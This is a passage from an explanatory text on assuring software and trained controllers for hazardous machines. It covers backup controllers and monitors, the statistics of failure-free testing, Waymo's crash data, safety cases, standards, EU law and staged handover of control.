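*Physical AI* (2026) stresses that the switch has to happen early enough to allow for delays in sensing and switching. Suppose the vessel's limit is 75 pounds per square inch, and the simple controller shuts off the steam, opens a second vent and starts the cooling water. The pressure is rising by 2 pounds per square inch every second, the backup takes 10 seconds to have any effect, and the pressure then climbs another 15 before it falls:

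- Rise during the delay: 2 × 10 = 20
- Latest safe moment to switch: 75 − 20 − 15 = 40 pounds per square inch

If the pressure is rising twice as fast, the monitor has to switch at 20, even if the later climb is no larger. An alarm set just below 75 would be useless in either case.

The Boeing 777 has a backup of this kind. Besides its complex normal flight software, the aircraft carries a simpler controller based on the Boeing 747's, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the simpler controller can handle. Sha adds that the simpler controller has to run on time, and that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt it.

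*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup does not have to do the same job as the main controller. In a car, a neural network might do the normal driving while a simple backup can only brake and stop. This makes Simplex attractive for trained components, which engineers cannot verify in the same way. The joint guidance of December 2025 similarly advises plants to return to conventional automation if an AI performs badly.

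### Tests with trained controllers

The pendulum that Nesti and colleagues used stands upright on a rotating arm and falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A small neural network with 769 adjustable numbers controlled the motor. The monitor combined the two angles and two speeds that describe the pendulum into one instability index:

V = xᵀPx

*x* is the list of four measurements and *P* is a table of weights. The researchers chose the weights so that the simple controller should be able to recover the pendulum from any state with V below 1. The network had control until V reached 1. The simple controller then took over until V fell below 0.1. Without the gap between these two thresholds, the controllers might have swapped control back and forth.

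When the pendulum received a strong push, the network drove it towards falling. The monitor switched control to the simple controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed. The researchers checked the edge of the safe region in simulation, varying the model's values by 5%. They found no unrecoverable state that the monitor would have classified as safe, but they acknowledge that such sampling is not a guarantee. A single bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. A stricter monitor would predict the next state, but the researchers left that out to save computing time and never saw the problem occur.

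The pendulum is an easy case because its sensors measure everything that matters. A car's monitor has to detect pedestrians, and the trained component may have just failed at that same task. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail along with the main controller if both use the same corrupted camera images or map, and that no filter can act on a hazard it cannot observe. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that used Uber's predictions would not have predicted a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

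Nesti and colleagues also tested a small rover driving down a corridor. Its neural network used a camera and lidar, and the monitor used the same lidar to keep the rover away from walls and obstacles. The backup prevented faults by the trained component in these tests. But if the lidar missed a glass door, both the network and the monitor could be wrong. The two controllers also ran on one chip, in separate partitions. *Physical AI* notes that a power problem can cause errors even in otherwise isolated components.

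Some monitors estimate whether a robot is about to fail by comparing its behaviour with past runs. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) explains that one such method can limit false alarms without guaranteeing that it will detect failures. For example, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets a guarantee of false alarms in no more than 5% of successful runs. A buyer therefore needs to know how many real failures the monitor has caught, and whether it caught them in time to act.

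### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these barriers work by stopping something, which is dangerous for an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway. The right action can also change within seconds. The Mars Polar Lander's software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on landing. According to Leveson and Thomas, false signals from the landing legs made it shut them down while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface.

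A walking robot also has no simple way to stop, because it may fall on someone if its motors switch off. *FAITH* (2026) describes a trained filter that keeps a humanoid robot away from a protected area. If no command is predicted to be safe, the filter tries to choose the least harmful one. In a demonstration, the robot recovered its balance after a light push, and the same controller could make it fall away from boxes that marked the protected area. The researchers gave no statistics on safety or harm for the real robot, and they say errors in training leave the filter without a formal guarantee. Choosing the least harmful fall is better than falling at random, but it protects people much less than an interlock that keeps them out of reach.

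False shutdowns cause problems even when stopping is safe. A rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. As designed, the device disabled cars that were being carried on a ferry, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.

People who have to deal with frequent false shutdowns are tempted to bypass the barrier that causes them. Return to the two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 demands, and suppose staff switch one of them off for 10% of the time:

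- Chance that this barrier fails on demand: 10% + 90% × 1/100 = 10.9%
- Chance that both fail: 10.9% × 1/100, or about 1 in 900

Harm is then expected once in about 900 years instead of once in 10,000, with the same equipment. The danger is even greater if staff bypass the barrier mostly when the process is behaving abnormally, because that is when the barrier is most likely to be needed.

Better sensors, or majority voting among three sensors, would give staff less reason to bypass a barrier, while a stricter rule against bypassing would not address the cause. If staff sometimes need to switch a barrier off for maintenance, the display should show that it is off, and the barrier should come back on automatically. Leveson reviewed several newer control systems and found that operators could turn off alarms without any indication on the screen. She recommends making it easy to put a machine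 in a safe state and hard to take it out of one.

Engineers also need to record every time a barrier acts. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller, as the Therac-20's fuses did, and recommends logging both the command the controller proposed and the one the robot carried out. After any change to the controller, monitor or backup, engineers have to retest all three together. Even a new camera or a different factory layout can bring back a hazard that an earlier test had ruled out, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*.

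## What evidence should be required before software may control a hazard

Barriers make software errors less dangerous, but a manager still has to decide whether the software and its barriers are good enough to use. A long test without failures can rule out frequent failures, but it can't show that software is safe enough when a single failure could kill hundreds of people.

### What a test without failures can prove

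Suppose a program runs for *n* hours without failing. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, the chance of this happening is e^(−λn). Statisticians commonly rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time:

- Highest rate not ruled out: e^(−λn) = 0.05
- Taking natural logarithms: λn = 2.996, or about 3
- 95% upper bound on the failure rate: λ ≈ 3/n

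After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 failures in 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. Six weeks of continuous operation without a failure therefore cannot rule out an average of one failure every two weeks. The bound holds only if the test resembles real use, someone would have noticed any failure, and nobody changed the program during the test.

A common target for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a system that just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. But showing by testing that a system meets the target would take 3 billion hours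 without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on 1,000.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. These systems are so expensive that developers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

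Finding and fixing errors during the test does not solve the problem, because the common errors appear first and the rare ones take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in another program's failures and estimated that it would meet their target after engineers had removed 23 errors, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

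A supplier's good record with other products is limited evidence about a new one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the method will fail on the next product is still 1 in 12.

### Getting more from a test

Computers are now fast enough to simulate enormous numbers of operating hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) welcome this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, but warn that the test itself then becomes the source of doubt. A billion simulated hours prove little if the simulator leaves out the conditions that cause failures, or if the program that checks the answers makes mistakes.

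A better approach for many machines is to demand less of the software by putting a separate shutdown device behind it. Suppose a factory will accept no more than one accident in a million hours:

- Software alone: 3 million hours without a failure, or about 342 years on one machine
- Software that gives a dangerous command no more than once in 1,000 hours: 3,000 hours without one, or about four months
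- Shutdown device that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands: 3,000 trials without a failure

Engineers can therefore run two feasible tests instead of an impossible one, as long as the software and the device fail independently. Testing can't establish that independence, so engineers have to support the assumption by examining what the two share. Butler and Finelli describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Even if the programs failed together 1,000 times as often as independence would predict, a 100-year test would probably show no joint failure.

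The acceptable failure rate also depends on the alternative to using the software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. They never proposed a single limit on what engineers can prove about all software. When the evidence is insufficient, they would rather have society openly accept a higher risk, or do without the system, than have engineers claim more than they can show.

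### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

A test provides evidence about the version tested. Suppose a program runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, and then an updated version runs for 100 hours without one. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the old version's failure rate is about 3 failures in 10,000 hours. If engineers can't say how the update affects the rest of the program, the bound for the new version is about 3 failures in 100 hours.

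Most updates leave most of a program unchanged, so discarding all the earlier evidence is usually too strict. But someone has to show that the change could not affect the parts that safety depends on. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in it. It is even harder to show that a change to a trained component is safe, because retraining has side effects.

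### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

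This is the minimum, because it assumes that the cars never kill anyone. If they killed people about as often as human drivers do, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't prove their cars safe before selling them by test driving alone, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever other methods they use.

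### Waymo's record

The best current record belongs to Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
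|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo calculated these figures itself, from crash reports it must send to the federal road safety regulator. It publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation, and it has described its methods in peer-reviewed journals.

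A comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which drivers are chosen. Waymo used police records of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Location matters because the human injury-crash rate in its comparison is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents the traffic Waymo's cars join. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

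Waymo also raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. This adjustment is reasonable. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

The comparison is also limited to surface streets. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo found the problem behind its June recall. None of the cities has much snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The average also combines crash types with different results. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

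The figures also combine every software version Waymo has used. The company drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, judging by the total through March of more than 220 million in Waymo (2026). Even if one version had driven all those miles, it would have covered less than a fifth of Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths, and it does not report them separately from serious injuries. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. That distance is just short of their minimum, which assumes no deaths. The cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim after one death, and about 578 million after two.

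Waymo also has indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A simulation by the developer is much weaker evidence than miles driven on real roads, but the large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely.

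Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing self-driving cars that were only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a company still needs enough evidence to show that its cars are slightly safer.

### What a safety case contains

To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, Waymo relies partly on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo does not use its crash statistics for this decision, but the later crash record helps to check whether the argument was right.

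A safety case has three parts: a claim about safety, an argument for it, and the evidence on which the argument depends. Suppose a factory wants new software to control a heated pressure vessel that can withstand 75 pounds per square inch. The main claim is that the software cannot burst the vessel while cooking a particular recipe. The argument is that other equipment will keep the pressure below the limit even if the software gives the worst possible commands. That depends on three smaller claims:

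| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| A separate switch shuts off the steam at 40 pounds per square inch | A wiring diagram and 300 trials without a failure | Can staff bypass the switch, or can sugar clog its gauge? |
| The relief valve can handle the recipe's worst reaction | Laboratory tests of the ingredients and a calculation of the valve's size | Did the laboratory test the same ingredients at the same concentration? |
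| The software cannot change the switch or the valve | A list of every device the software can command | Could a later update add a connection? |

The 300 trials support a failure rate of no more than 1 in 100, so the factory also has to show that that rate is low enough. Writing the argument down makes missing evidence easier to see. The company that ran Reactor 6 had no document explaining how it chose the relief valve's size, so it could not have filled in the second row.

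### Paperwork for a decision already made

The best-known criticism of safety cases came after a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It appeared in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft before the accident, and Haddon-Cave considered it the best opportunity to find the design flaws that caused the fire.

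He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence.

The same thing can happen whenever a company writes a safety case after deciding to use a system. The writers know which answer their managers want, and they can always find some evidence for it. A long document also looks thorough, which may hide the fact that nobody has examined the most dangerous fault. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but use shorter documents that concentrated on the main risks and that the people operating the aircraft could understand and help write.

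The usual remedy is to have someone with no stake in approval look for reasons why the system is unsafe. Hiring an outside firm is not enough to ensure this. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to examine the work properly. Reviewers need access to the evidence, time to repeat some of the tests, and a contract that pays them the same whatever they conclude. They should begin before the company buys the system, and the manager should have to answer each objection in writing.

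### When AI drafts the hazard analysis

Engineers increasingly ask language models to draft the list of hazards on which a safety case depends. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that this can narrow what the engineers look for. A model asked about a care robot might list mechanical failures and collisions. An engineer could check every item and still overlook that a person with dementia may not understand the robot's warnings.

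Siddique illustrates the effect with invented numbers. An engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards, and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, four things reduce the chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed:

- The AI's categories draw attention away from some kinds of hazard (× 0.8).
- The engineer spends most of the time checking the list, and only 30% looking for omissions (× 0.3).
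- The engineer doubts some findings because the AI did not have them (× 0.7).
- Managers allow less time because the AI has already produced a draft (× 0.6).

The engineer then finds only 85% × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed. Together they find 65% + 35% × 8.6% ≈ 68%, well below the 85% the engineer would have found alone. If the engineer finishes a list first and then asks the AI for anything missing, the total rises to about 90%.

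Siddique also calculates 88% when people and AI work separately and then combine their lists, but this assumes three engineers instead of one. With one engineer, the same formula gives about 84%, slightly worse than working without AI. These results all depend on numbers that nobody has measured in safety work. Working separately before combining lists is still sensible advice, as it is for operators to record their own judgement first.

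The experiments Siddique cites give the concern some support. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA hazard analysis. In another, with 758 consultants, those using AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Siddique therefore wants assessors to ask how a team used AI as well as which AI it used. Two lists of hazards can look identical even if engineers thought hard about one and merely edited the other.

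### What the standards ask

The main international standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. It gives each safety function, such as shutting off steam at a set pressure, a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 according to how much the function has to reduce the risk. For functions that work continuously, each level has a range of acceptable rates of dangerous failure. The 3/n rule gives the testing time needed to demonstrate the highest rate in each range:

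| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without a failure | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for the higher levels, so IEC 61508 also recommends methods for specifying, writing and checking the software, which become stricter as the level rises. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, even though another part of it acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate the required reliability that way.

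Good development methods should reduce errors, but following them does not show how often the finished program fails. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that experts still disagreed about what developers prove by following the methods for a given safety level. A manager who hears that software "meets level 3" should ask whether anyone has measured how often it fails or only checked how its developers worked.

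IEC 61508 gives little guidance on trained components, so standards bodies have begun to add some. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, classifies AI by how far existing safety methods can deal with it and by how directly it affects a safety function. As a technical report, it describes methods but sets no requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements, but Siddique's 2026 paper still lists its first part as a committee draft. Siddique criticises the draft for treating an AI tool's output as either right or wrong, because a plausible but incomplete list of hazards may be more dangerous than an obvious mistake.

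Road vehicles have more specific guidance. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain. It calls for developers to look for unfamiliar dangerous situations as well as test known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers trained components in vehicles, including their training data and their performance after release. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case for autonomous products. It lists the topics the case must address, but developers must justify the level of safety they consider sufficient.

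Together these documents give engineers a good list of things to check, but none of them provides a simple test that would prove a neural network safe. They are generally voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. It expressly requires developers to design for the risk that people will rely too much on the system. High-risk uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

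The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A company installing AI in a power network in late 2026 therefore does not yet have to meet these duties, although other safety laws still apply.

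The EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It will require an outside body to assess certain machines and safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, if the learned part performs a safety function. It also requires such machines to stay within their defined task and space. The wording leaves it unclear whether the assessment rule covers a component that stopped learning before installation. The rule would not cover a trained controller that performs no safety function, even if a separate barrier has to catch its mistakes.

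### Questions a manager should have answered in writing

A manager without technical training can still insist on clear answers before approving a system. Written answers are harder to soften as they pass up through the organisation, and they show later what people knew at the time. Some answers should delay approval whatever the rest of the evidence looks like:

| Question | Answer that should delay approval |
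|---|---|
| What is the worst the machine can do if the software gives a wrong command? | "The software would never do that." |
| In what conditions may it operate, and what happens when they change? | "It works everywhere." |
| How long did you test this version, and how many times did it fail? | A total that includes other versions, or a claimed failure rate below 3/n with no other evidence |
| What prevents an injury if the software is wrong? | "The operator will notice." |
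| Who tried to show that it was unsafe, and which objections remain? | The name of someone who works for the supplier or the project |
| What will you test again after an update? | "Only the part we changed," with no explanation |
| Who can stop it, and how long does that take? | A telephone number for the supplier |

The question about operating conditions is especially important for a general-purpose language model. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that nobody can assess such a model's risks without defined conditions, because it has too many possible uses. It recommends adopting a practice of self-driving car developers, who specify the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car may drive. For a sawmill's kiln, the specification might name the species and thickness of the boards, the permitted humidity, and the sensors that must be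 working.

### Giving the software control in stages

A company can collect much of the evidence by giving the software more control only as it earns it. A reasonable plan for a single industrial process would have these stages:

| Stage | What the software does | What has to be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Responds to recorded and simulated readings, including false ones | Engineers have tested every known hazard and explained every failure |
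| Silent operation | Receives live readings but has no connection to the controls | It has run long enough to support the required failure rate |
| Advice | Shows a recommendation after the operator has recorded a decision | Operators reject wrong advice, including errors that trainers have inserted |
| Limited control | Changes one setting on one machine, within fixed limits | The barriers have passed their tests and seldom have to act |
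| Wider control | Runs more machines or recipes, a few at a time | Each new machine or recipe has its own evidence |

Silent operation is safe, but it can't show how the process would respond to the software's commands, because the machine never receives them. Limited control shows that response while putting only one machine at risk.

The number of machines matters as much as the failure rate. In the earlier example, the software gives a dangerous command no more than once in 1,000 hours, and the shutdown device behind it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. If both just meet these limits and fail independently, one machine running continuously would have an accident about once in 114 years, and a hundred machines would have one about every 14 months. A company that succeeds with one machine therefore needs stronger evidence before it installs the same software on a hundred.

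After an update, the software should repeat simulation and silent operation, though it may do so more quickly if engineers can show that the change was small. The company also needs to keep the old version, or a way to run the process by hand, so that pressure to maintain production does not lead it to use an untested version.

### Who may stop it

The operator should be able to put the machine in a safe state immediately, without asking permission, and so should anyone else who sees a person in danger. The plan should also list events that automatically end the software's control, such as a barrier failing a test, sensors disagreeing, or conditions falling outside those the engineers specified. If stopping a process suddenly is dangerous, the plan must define which backup takes over and how quickly.

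A machine that has stopped should be restarted only after the manager responsible for it and an engineer outside the project both know why it stopped and agree in writing to restart it. The supplier can explain a fault and propose a repair, but should not be able to restart the machine remotely or overrule the manager or the engineer.

These rules will fail if people suffer for using them. An operator who stops a production line for a false alarm may cost the company thousands of pounds, and may hesitate to stop it again if the manager reacts badly. The manager should therefore agree in writing, in advance, that nobody will be disciplined for stopping the machine in good faith.
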